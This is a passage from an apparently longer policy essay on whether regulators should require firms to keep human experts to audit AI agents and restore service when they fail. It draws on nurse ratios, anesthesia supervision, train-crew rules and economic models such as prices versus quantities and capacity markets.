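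It is hard to say how many cancers the 100-slide limit has prevented, because it applied to the whole country at once, leaving no similar laboratories without it for comparison. Better evidence comes from what happened when machines took over part of the work. One imaging system scans each slide and directs the screener to 22 small areas. If the screener looks only at those areas and sees nothing suspicious, American regulators count the slide as half, so a screener may read 200 such slides a day.

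That allowance appears to be too generous. In 2010 Tarik Elsheikh and colleagues tested screeners at different workloads with this system and found that accuracy fell significantly when they read more than 100 slides a day. The study was small, but the American Society of Cytopathology later recommended that laboratories using such systems average no more than 70 slides a day per screener. Halving the area to examine doesn't necessarily halve the work, since the screener still has to make a judgment about every patient. Regulators could make the same mistake if they count each AI-assisted case as less than a full case.

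### Did nurse ratios help patients?

In 1999 California became the first American state to pass a law requiring minimum nurse-to-patient ratios throughout its hospitals. Nurses had complained for years that cost cutting left them with too many patients. The ratios took effect in 2004 and depend on the type of ward. A nurse may have at most two patients in intensive care and at most five on a general medical or surgical ward, where the limit was six in the first year. The limits apply at all times, including during breaks, and hospitals must add nurses when patients are sicker than usual.

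The law clearly changed staffing. Whether it helped patients is harder to establish, and the answer has depended on how researchers made the comparison.

| Study | Comparison | Result for patients |
|---|---|---|
| Aiken and colleagues, 2010 | Hospitals in California, New Jersey and Pennsylvania at one time | Fewer deaths where nurses had fewer patients |
| Cook and colleagues, 2012 | California hospitals before and after the law, according to how much they had to change | No measurable improvement |
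| Mark and colleagues, 2013 | California hospitals and hospitals in other states, before and after | Mixed |
| McHugh and colleagues, 2021 | Hospitals in Queensland, Australia, with and without ratios, before and after | Fewer deaths |

Linda Aiken and colleagues surveyed more than 22,000 nurses in 2006 and linked their answers to patient records. They estimated that with California's nurse-to-patient ratios, New Jersey would have had 13.9 percent fewer deaths among surgical patients and Pennsylvania 10.6 percent fewer. Hospitals that employ more nurses may also have better surgeons, newer equipment or richer patients. The researchers adjusted for many such differences, but a comparison at a single point in time can't rule out the effects of those they didn't measure.

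Andrew Cook and colleagues avoided much of this problem by following the same hospitals over time. If extra nurses improve patient outcomes, hospitals that the law forced to hire the most should have improved more than those that already complied. The hospitals furthest from compliance did hire more nurses, but they did not improve more on the study's two measures, pressure ulcers and deaths among patients who had developed complications. This design gives more convincing evidence of what the law itself caused, but it is less able to detect a small benefit because it relies on modest changes in staffing and on billing records that capture complications imperfectly. Hospitals may also have paid for the extra nurses by cutting something else that helped patients.

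Barbara Mark and colleagues also included hospitals in other states, which had no such law. Deaths after complications fell more in some groups of California hospitals than in the other states, but infections from medical care rose more in some groups, and changes in two other complications did not differ significantly. Recorded infections may have risen more because nurses with fewer patients notice and record more of them.

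The best evidence for ratios comes from Queensland, which in 2016 required an average of no more than four patients per nurse by day and seven at night on certain wards. Matthew McHugh and colleagues compared 27 hospitals subject to the rule with 28 that weren't. Two years later, the odds of dying within 30 days had fallen by 11 percent in the first group and had not changed significantly in the second. Shorter stays and fewer readmissions saved about twice what the extra nurses cost. The government chose which hospitals to include, so other differences between the groups may have contributed.

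Together, the studies suggest that more nurses help where staffing is poor, but that a law requiring them doesn't reliably produce a measurable benefit. Nurses also do much more than watch for errors. Patients need medicine and care every hour, whereas a retained expert may have nothing to correct for months.

### One anesthesiologist, several operations

Anesthesia is a closer comparison to one expert supervising several AI agents. In many American hospitals, a nurse anesthetist or a trainee stays with each patient during surgery while an anesthesiologist oversees several operating rooms. Medicare, the federal insurance program for older people, pays anesthesiologists for directing this care only if they cover no more than four operations at once. They must also examine each patient beforehand, take part in the most demanding moments and remain available for emergencies.

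In 2022 Michael Burns and colleagues examined whether patients do worse when their anesthesiologist covers more operations at once. They used the records of 578,815 adults who had surgery at 23 American hospitals between 2010 and 2017, and matched similar patients whose anesthesiologists had covered different numbers of operations. The outcome was death within 30 days or one of six kinds of major complication.

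| Overlapping operations per anesthesiologist, on average | Patients who died or had a major complication |
|---|---|
| More than 1, up to 2 | 5.06% |
| More than 2, up to 3 | 5.25% |
| More than 3, up to 4 | 5.75% |

The last group is within Medicare's limit, but about one more patient in every 145 had a bad outcome than in the first group. Four operating rooms that each handle three operations a day, 250 days a year, would perform 3,000 operations a year. If the ratio caused the whole difference, replacing two anesthesiologists with one across those rooms would lead to about 21 more deaths or major complications a year. If the second anesthesiologist costs $500,000 a year, preventing each death or major complication would cost about $24,000, a low price for avoiding such severe harm.

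Hospitals did not assign the ratios at random, however. They try to give anesthesiologists fewer rooms when patients are sicker, which would make thin coverage look safer than it is. But thin coverage may also coincide with busy days when surgeons and ward nurses are overstretched, which would make it look more dangerous than it is. The matching accounted for recorded differences between patients and operations, but probably not for every other cause of bad outcomes.

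An average ratio also does not show when several patients need the anesthesiologist at once. Richard Epstein and Franklin Dexter simulated this in 2012 using a year of records from one hospital. Even with two rooms per anesthesiologist, the anesthesiologist would be unable to attend at least one critical moment on 35 percent of days. With three rooms, this would happen on 99 percent of days. Most of the conflicts came in the morning, when the first operations start at about the same time. Hospitals can reduce these conflicts without adding staff by staggering the start times. A firm whose agents all send their hardest cases for approval at the end of the month could likewise spread out those requests.

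### Two people on every train

A staffing requirement can outlast the evidence for it, as happened on American railroads. In the early twentieth century, many states passed "full crew" laws that set minimum crew sizes for trains. Some of these laws required a fireman, whose main job on a steam locomotive was to tend the fire. Arkansas still required firemen on some freight trains in the 1960s, although diesel locomotives had no fire to tend. A lower court found that the state's crew laws no longer had any substantial effect on safety, but the Supreme Court upheld them in 1968, holding that weighing the evidence was the legislature's job.

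The modern dispute is about whether a freight train needs a conductor as well as an engineer. Unions point to the 2013 disaster in Lac-Mégantic, Canada, when an unattended oil train rolled into the town and killed 47 people. Its only crew member had parked it for the night without setting enough hand brakes. A second person might have noticed, but Canada's accident investigators could not conclude that having a single operator had contributed to the accident. In the same year, an oil train hit a derailed grain train in North Dakota, and crew members helped pull undamaged tank cars away from the fire. A comparison of accident rates would miss this benefit because it came after the collision.

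Railroads reply that many European trains run with one driver, and that American railroads have installed systems that automatically stop a train before certain accidents. In their view, the two-person rule mainly protects jobs. Some have proposed moving conductors from the cab to trucks, so that each could help several trains. These conductors would take longer to reach a problem than one on board, but would have a vehicle and tools. Unions have an interest in the number of jobs, as railroads do in lower wages, but neither motive shows whether the second person makes trains safer.

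The Federal Railroad Administration, which regulates railroad safety, has changed its position on crew size several times. When it proposed a two-person rule in 2016, it admitted that it had no reliable statistics on whether one-person crews were more or less safe. It withdrew the proposal in 2019, and a federal appeals court overturned the withdrawal in 2021. In April 2024 the agency adopted a rule that generally required two people but allowed exceptions, including for railroads that could show through a risk assessment that one person would be as safe. Railroads then challenged the rule in court. Several states have their own two-person crew laws.

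The statistics are missing partly because one-person freight trains are rare in the United States. A rule that requires two people everywhere keeps them rare, so nobody learns whether the second person is needed. Allowing monitored exceptions, as the 2024 rule did, can gradually produce that evidence. It also puts the burden of proof on the railroad, which makes more sense where a mistake could destroy a town than on a quiet line that carries gravel.

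### Why some numbers work better than others

The smear limit is probably the best designed of these rules, because each slide takes roughly the same amount of work and an inspector can count them. The work per patient varies more, so California needs a separate ratio for each type of ward. A two-person crew rule is the easiest to check, but it requires the same crew whether the train carries gravel through empty country or oil through a city. Insurance claims vary at least as much as patients do, so a rule for AI agents would have to count difficult work more heavily than easy work.

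A required number of staff also has little value if firms can meet it with unqualified people. Nurses need a license, and screeners must pass a test every year. Jiangmen requires remote safety officers to complete 40 hours of training and 50 hours of practice operating test vehicles remotely. Nobody licenses people to audit AI agents, so a law that simply required four "reviewers" would let a claims firm hire anyone.

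Enforcement depends on both the penalty and the chance of being caught. Since 2020, California hospitals have faced fines of $15,000 for a first violation of the nurse ratios and $30,000 for later ones. Suppose a hospital saves $1,000 by leaving one shift short of a nurse, and inspectors detect one such shortage in 20. The expected fine for a first violation is $750, so the hospital still saves money by breaking the rule. It loses money on later violations, when the expected fine is $1,500. Medicare's limit for anesthesiologists needs fewer inspectors because hospitals must already report who covered which operation to get paid, and a false report is fraud.

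Even a well-enforced staffing rule can't quickly increase the number of qualified people. California's hospitals had to compete for nurses, and in 2009 Barbara Mark and colleagues found that nurses' pay had risen by up to 12 percent more in the state's cities than in cities elsewhere. Higher pay attracts people to a profession but also raises the cost of the rule.

A fixed ratio can become harder to staff as automation spreads. Wong reports Goldman Sachs forecasts that China will have 3.1 million robotaxis by 2035 and that each remote worker will handle 26 of them by then. If all the robotaxis were in service, that would require about 120,000 workers on duty at once. The current ratio of one remote officer to three vehicles would require more than a million, and most of them would have nothing to do if cars rarely need help and rarely fail together.

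Robotaxi companies could at least train people quickly. New staff at Pony.ai spend about a month in training and then six months working under an experienced colleague. Claims experts take much longer to train. California gave its hospitals just over four years between passing the nurse law and enforcing the first ratios. In that time, a claims junior who started on the day a similar law passed would have finished only the first stage of training.

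## How could a staffing rule for AI agents be designed, and what are the alternatives?

As of early December 2026, no general rule anywhere seems to set how many people a firm must keep per AI agent, and no bill, union contract or regulator's guidance seems to propose one. China's robotaxi ratio comes closest, but it is based on the number of vehicles. Lawmakers have mostly decided when a person must be involved and let firms decide how many people that takes.

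California's No Robo Bosses Act is typical. Governor Gavin Newsom has signed it (Hale, *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'*, 2026). The Act bars employers from disciplining or firing someone based solely on an automated system's output. If they rely mainly on the system, a person has to "corroborate" the output, according to Tobey, Carr and Atleson's *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (2026). Neither account mentions a limit on how many dismissals one person may corroborate in a day.

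The Financial Stability Board took a similar approach in October, when it published final guidance saying that firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when agents must get human approval (The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*, 2026). Unions have bargained for a say in how employers use AI. The health care provider Kaiser Permanente, for example, agreed to include workers' views in its AI decisions (MIT Sloan's *What employers can learn from Kaiser Permanente’s AI labor deal*). Another California bill, AB 1609, would require companies with at least $500 million in yearly revenue to let callers speak to a person (MATR's *Proposed Calif. law prioritizes human customer service agents over AI*, 2026). Companies would then need staff who can do the work, but the bill is mainly meant to give callers access to a person rather than to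 provide oversight.

*The Workforce Plan Needs a New Column* (2026) traces the phrase "human-agent ratio" to Microsoft's 2025 Work Trend Index, where it is a question for managers planning their workforce.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), which Australia's industry department commissioned, comes closest to a numerical proposal. It recommends that each firm define how many reviews a person can sustain in a given period, with separate limits for different levels of risk. If the agents produce more than the reviewers can handle, the firm has to slow them down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. Suppose a reviewer can handle 80 high-risk cases a day and the agents produce 240. A firm with two reviewers must hire a third or cut the agents' output to 160. This ties the agents' output to the number of reviewers, so nobody has to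 count agents.

Nobody knows what the limit should be. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes that research has not established the right threshold, especially for people who supervise many agents at once. *The CASE Framework* (2026) would still block a firm from deploying agents unless:

human variety × gain ≥ agent variety

Variety is roughly the number of different situations that people can handle or agents can create. Gain is the factor by which sorting and summarizing tools multiply the number people can handle. If agents create 2,000 situations a day that need judgment, and each of ten people can handle 50, the tools need a gain of four. The formula helps clarify the problem, but firms can't measure variety precisely. Much of the gain comes from AI that decides which cases people see, and if that AI shares the agents' blind spots, a firm could satisfy the formula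 and still miss the worst errors.

### What should a rule count?

A ratio of people to agents would be easy to evade because a firm can change how much work each agent does, whereas a hospital can't merge its patients to satisfy a nurse ratio. Suppose a law required one expert for every 50 agents. A firm with 200 agents would need four experts, but if its engineers merged those agents into 50 that each did four times as much, it would need only one expert for the same claims. Another firm might start a new copy of its agent for every claim and delete it afterwards, so it would have thousands of agents at noon and none at midnight.

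Joshua Sharfstein, a former senior official at the US Food and Drug Administration, pointed out that one agent can affect more people's health in a day than any licensed clinician (Nonalgorithmic's *Who sets the rules of engagement for AI agents?*, 2026). He was arguing against licensing agents like clinicians, but the same point is also a reason not to count them like staff. The Financial Stability Board dropped a recommendation to treat AI as "synthetic employees" from its final guidance.

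Counting experts is no better if the count doesn't account for skill. If the claims firm's four experts have lost half their skill and do the work of two, a failure costs $14 million instead of $7.5 million. Society's yearly cost is then $2.20 million, compared with $1.80 million for two fully skilled experts and $1.55 million for four. Yet the team of four with reduced skills would pass a headcount rule that the two-person team would fail.

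A rule could instead base the required number of experts on the number of consequential decisions, such as one expert for every 100,000 settlements. Merging agents would not change that number. But the regulator would have to define what counts as one decision. If an agent changes how it reads one policy clause and underpays 5,000 people, it has arguably made either one decision or 5,000. Counting the people affected is safer. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reports that oversight is hardest to scale up where work is easy to do and hard to verify, so the regulator should also give more weight to decisions that are hard to check. For example, a back-injury claim might count as 50 windshield claims.

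Minimum review times would rule out one-second approvals, but the right minimum varies enormously from case to case. Notice & Comment, a blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, criticizes a plan by the US government's DOGE team to give people 12 minutes to review each AI-generated proposal for repealing regulations. Twelve minutes would be more than enough for a windshield claim. If the claims firm's agents settle 400,000 claims a year, five minutes on each would cost $3.3 million in experts' time, more than the $3 million in harm expected if the firm had no experts. A minimum therefore makes sense only for risky cases or a random sample.

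People can also spend the time without using it well. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that software developers mostly skimmed what their agents had done, and treats this as a necessary adaptation because they couldn't read everything. A timer that keeps a file open for five minutes doesn't ensure that anyone reads it.

The best measure of recovery is probably how long the firm takes to restore essential service with its AI agents switched off. A drill like this tests skill, time, authority and access together, and a firm can pass it with fewer, better experts. Similarly, British financial regulators already require banks and insurers to decide how much disruption each important service can tolerate and, since March 2025, to be able to stay within that limit. Those rules don't require the backup to be human, and a rule for AI agents need not either, as long as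 the backup works when the main agents fail.

Drills have weaknesses too. A firm that knows the date can bring in temporary help. Twenty firms that rely on the same ten contractors could all pass on different days, so a regulator should sometimes hold simultaneous drills for all firms that use a particular model. Drills also do not show whether auditors catch errors while the agents are running.

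Firms can plant errors in the agents' work to test whether reviewers have enough time to catch them. Reid and colleagues suggest measuring what reviewers catch under their normal workload, and rechecking real past cases with enough time to establish the right answer. If reviewers catch 60 of 100 errors at their usual pace and 90 when they have plenty of time, the firm should reduce their workload before paying for more training, but more time won't help if they catch 60 either way.

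*Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (Boddy and Joseph, 2025) proposes limiting the agents instead of setting staffing levels. Regulators would measure how rigid an agent's preferences are, how much it does without asking anyone, and how persistently it pursues a goal. They could then set stricter limits in sensitive fields. The measurements would come from the model's internal activity, and the method still needs testing. Firms would still need staff, because an agent that more often asks for help needs more people to answer it.

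### A fixed number or a fixed payment?

A regulator could require a certain number of capable experts, or pay firms a fixed amount for each one and let them choose the number. If the regulator knew all the costs and benefits, either method could produce the best result. In "Prices vs. Quantities" (1974), the economist Martin Weitzman worked out which is better when the regulator has to act before knowing the costs:

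advantage of a price = σ² × (c − b) / (2 × c²)

Here σ² is the variance of the cost around the regulator's estimate. With each expert hired, the cost of one more rises by c, because firms have to attract people from better jobs, and the harm that one more prevents falls by b. If b is larger than c, the advantage is negative and a fixed number of experts is better.

Suppose a regulator expects the best number of experts in an industry to be 100, with the last one costing $200,000 and preventing $200,000 of harm a year. The actual cost is equally likely to be $20,000 higher or lower, and c is $1,000.

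| | Steep harm curve (b = $4,000) | Flat harm curve (b = $250) |
|---|---|---|
| Best number if experts cost more than expected | 96 | 84 |
| Best number if experts cost less than expected | 104 | 116 |
| Number under a fixed requirement | 100 | 100 |
| Number under a fixed payment | 80 or 120 | 80 or 120 |
| Yearly waste under a fixed requirement | $40,000 | $160,000 |
| Yearly waste under a fixed payment | $640,000 | $10,000 |

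With a fixed payment, firms hire 20 fewer experts when experts are expensive. That does little damage if the harm curve is flat and a lot if it is steep.

Recovery often has a steep curve. Suppose 100 urgent claims arrive each day and one person can settle ten. Ten people can keep up, but with nine, the backlog grows by ten claims a day and reaches 300 after a month. Auditing has a flatter curve. In the earlier example of a misread clause, reviewing 120 random settlements instead of 150 only lowers the chance of seeing an affected one from 95 to 91 percent. So a regulator should lean towards a fixed standard for recovery and a financial incentive for auditing.

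Fixed standards also gain an advantage over fixed payments when costs and benefits tend to be high at the same time, as Robert Stavins showed in 1996. If agents take over routine claims everywhere, experts may become both more expensive and more valuable, because fewer people elsewhere can help in a failure. A fixed payment would then buy fewer experts when society needs more.

Under full liability, a firm pays for all the harm it causes at any staffing level, rather than a fixed price in Weitzman's sense. It can therefore choose the right level even if the regulator knows nothing about the firm's costs. The choice between setting a price and setting a quantity matters when liability fails, for instance because the firm can't pay or victims can't trace the harm.

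Regulators can also combine quantity limits with fees, a mixture that Marc Roberts and Michael Spence showed in 1976 can do better than either alone. For example, a regulator could require the claims firm to have four experts but let it pay $150,000 a year for each one missing, which is the yearly harm to others that the fourth expert prevents. At the usual cost of $200,000, the firm would hire the fourth. If a shortage raised the cost above $250,000, the firm would pay the fee instead, and society would also be better off, because the fourth expert prevents only $250,000 of harm in total.

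### Capital, training and disclosure

Other policies address particular reasons why firms keep too few experts.

| Policy | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|
| Capital requirements | The firm can't pay for the harm it causes |
| Training levies and subsidies | Other employers benefit from training |
| Simulated practice | Experts lose skill |
| Disclosure | Customers and investors can't judge oversight |
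| A public expert reserve | Many firms fail at once |
| Standby payments | Experts can't earn enough from rare failures |

A capital requirement makes a firm hold enough of its own money to absorb losses. Banks must hold more against risky loans, and a regulator could likewise require more from firms that would recover badly. The claims firm might have to hold $30 million with no experts, $14 million with two and $7.5 million with four. If holding capital costs 5 percent a year, the fourth expert saves the firm $125,000 in capital costs and $100,000 in expected losses, so the firm would hire that person even though it bears only 40 percent of the harm. It would not hire a fifth, who would save only $135,000.

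This version is easier on small firms than a flat minimum. A firm with $12 million could stay in business by keeping three experts, which would reduce its capital requirement to $10 million. But the regulator has to estimate the loss at every staffing level, and capital can't settle a claim during a failure. If the firm were already liable for all the harm, the requirement would also push it to hire a fifth expert whom society doesn't need.

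A small subsidy can be enough when training costs only a little more than the junior and the firm together would gain. In the earlier example, the gap was $15,000. A subsidy just above that would make the training worthwhile for them, and society would gain $60,000. If 20 firms each trained one junior every four years, a levy of about $3,750 per firm per year would fund the subsidies. The risk is that firms use the money for training they would have done anyway, or for something else. Britain introduced an apprenticeship levy in 2017, and apprenticeship starts in England fell by about a quarter in the following academic year. Many employers spent the money on courses for existing staff. A levy for future experts should therefore pay only for new trainees, and preferably only when they pass a test without AI.

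Training more people won't help if they later lose their skill. In the earlier example, practice cost the claims firm $200,000 a year but saved it only $134,000, so a subsidy of about $66,000 a year would make the practice worth paying for. Public money may achieve more if it pays for the simulator, because many firms can use the same simulated cases. In *Execution is becoming cheap, trust is not*, Wu (2026) also suggests apprenticeships in which juniors learn to check AI work under supervision.

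Laws can give people real practice by reserving some work for them. Khan describes an Illinois bill that would stop AI from performing nursing assessments or deciding on triage, admissions and discharges. Reid and colleagues suggest the milder option of reserving a share of decisions for people, partly to maintain their skills. Reserving a share is usually better, because a complete ban lowers accuracy in every case that AI would have handled better.

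Disclosure would cost firms little and could help customers tell a well-staffed firm from a poorly staffed one. Khan mentions bills that would make companies report whether, and how far, a human reviewer takes part in decisions. That information is too vague to be much use, since a firm whose reviewers approve each claim in one second could truthfully report that a person reviews them all. Firms should publish their recovery times and the share of planted errors their reviewers catch, measured the same way at every firm. An insurer could use those figures to choose a claims company. Disclosure would do little about harm to third parties, because someone like a driver hit by the insurer's policyholder couldn't act on the figures. It might help shareholders notice when a manager with a short tenure is running down the firm's expertise.

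### A public expert reserve

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* argues that governments should treat the infrastructure for verifying AI work as a public good. Wu's examples are shared benchmarks, audit trails and incident registries. A firm gains nothing by warning competitors about a fault it has found, a problem that liability can't solve but an incident registry would address.

A government could apply the same reasoning to people and pay a reserve of experts to help when many firms fail at once. Unlike a company that runs a pool for profit, it could plan for a failure that affects every customer on the same day. It could also consider harm to policyholders when deciding whom to help first. The reservists would need regular practice, and they would still not know some things about each firm, such as an old promise about flood cover.

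The main danger is that firms would stop keeping their own experts. Suppose 20 firms like the claims firm all use the same model, and each keeps two experts. The government hires 40 more and provides them free, so that every firm has four when the model fails. With two free experts available, a firm that keeps one of its own would pay $200,000 a year to save only $160,000, so each firm dismisses both of its experts. Every firm is then back to two experts in a failure. The yearly cost to society is still $36 million, but taxpayers now pay $8 million of it. To avoid this, the government could make firms pass a recovery test with their own staff before they can call on the reserve.

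### Paying experts to stand by

Electricity grids have a similar problem with power plants that run only when demand is unusually high. Suppose a backup plant costs $80,000 a year per megawatt of capacity to keep ready, and it runs for 20 hours a year. It has to earn $4,000 per megawatt-hour above its fuel costs. If regulators cap prices so that it can earn only $1,000, it makes $20,000 per megawatt and falls $60,000 short. Energy economists call this gap "missing money." Owners who can't recover that money close the plant or never build it, even if consumers would gladly pay to avoid blackouts.

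Capacity markets are one solution. The grid operator works out how much capacity it will need and holds an auction in which plant owners offer to be available. The winners receive a regular payment whether or not the grid needs their power, but they pay a penalty if they fail to supply it when needed. In the example, a payment of $60,000 per megawatt would keep the plant open.

The missing money for experts comes partly from liability. In the earlier example of a common failure, a rescuer earns money in only one year out of ten. Those earnings average $160,000 a year, which is $40,000 less than it costs to stay ready. A $1 million cap on emergency pay would widen the gap to $100,000.

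A standby payment for outside rescuers alone would repeat the mistake of the free reserve, because relying on them would become cheaper than keeping staff. Grid operators pay existing plants as well as new ones, and a standby scheme should likewise pay for experts that firms already employ. If the scheme paid slightly above $100,000 for every expert who passes a test, the claims firm would keep four experts, and above $140,000 it would keep five. At the lower payment, the scheme would cost a little over $8 million a year for 20 firms, half of it for experts they would have kept anyway. The payments are transfers, so they don't add to society's yearly cost, which would still fall from $36 million to $31 million.

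A charge of about $1 per AI settlement could fund the scheme if every firm settled 400,000 claims a year. The charge would not depend on how many experts a firm kept, so it would not weaken the incentive to keep them.

The test matters as much as the payment, because a scheme that paid $100,000 for anyone with the job title "reviewer" would let the firm hire people at $60,000 and make a profit on each. Even power plants, which are easier to inspect than experts, sometimes fail to deliver. During a storm in December 2022, almost a quarter of the capacity on PJM, the largest American grid, was unavailable, and PJM initially charged the plants' owners about $1.8 billion in penalties.

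Some economists would rather remove the cause of missing money than compensate for it. Texas, for example, has no capacity market and instead lets electricity prices rise very high during shortages. The equivalent for experts is to make firms liable for all the harm they cause. Firms would then bid enough during a common failure to pay for all 40 rescuers, if they had the money.

### Would a rule do more harm than good?

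The most obvious objection is cost. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that oversight can be expensive enough to undermine the main attraction of agents, their ability to work on their own. Passi and Singh likewise accept that agents lose much of their practical value if people have to review every action. A recovery drill and a sample of planted errors avoid most of that expense. The rule also doesn't have to set exactly the right number of experts. Making the claims firm keep three or five experts instead of four would waste $50,000 a year, while leaving the firm alone wastes $250,000.

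The objection is much stronger if failures are rarer than the regulator thinks. If the true chance is 2 percent a year, society's annual cost is $600,000 with either no experts or one, and $950,000 with four. The firm would employ none without a rule, so requiring four would waste $350,000 a year. A regulator with little evidence about failure rates should therefore start with the firms whose failures would do the most harm, and require drills before setting a minimum number of experts.

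Critics also expect firms to treat the rule as box-ticking. A person in the loop helps only if that person "can independently see into the loop," as Mitchell and colleagues put it, and a firm can meet a headcount requirement without giving its reviewers that view. Testing how well reviewers perform answers most of this objection, though firms will train people for the test, as schools do. Regulators can make that harder by changing the planted errors and choosing the drill dates themselves.

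Staffing rules can protect established firms and professions from competition. A minimum of four experts costs $800,000 a year whether a firm settles 4,000 claims or 400,000, so it could drive small firms out. Existing experts would also gain if the law counted only people with a license that those experts controlled. A 2015 White House report found that licensing raised prices in many occupations, while most studies found no improvement in quality. A fairer rule would scale the minimum with the harm a firm could do, let small firms share experts, and count anyone who passes the test, whatever their qualifications. Experts shared among firms that use the same model should count for less.

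A rule could also require more experts than exist, and new ones take years to train. The government can announce the rule early, raise the requirement in steps and let firms pay the $150,000 fee in the meantime. Spending the fees on training would help to reduce the shortage.

Finally, AI may improve so quickly that any fixed staffing number is soon out of date. If the claims firm's yearly chance of failure fell from 10 to 5 percent, the best number for society would fall from four to two or three. At 2 percent, it would be one or none. Staffing rules can also outlast their purpose, as the rules that kept firemen on diesel trains did. A recovery standard would stay useful longer than a fixed number, because a firm could meet it with a reliable backup agent once one exists. An expiry date would also make lawmakers review the evidence again.

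Better AI doesn't always reduce the need for experts. If failures became half as common and firms trusted agents with twice as much, so that each failure did twice the harm, four experts would still be best. If a rule expired too early, the experts could be gone before anyone discovered the mistake. Regulators could guard against that by lowering the requirement one expert at a time and running drills before each further cut.
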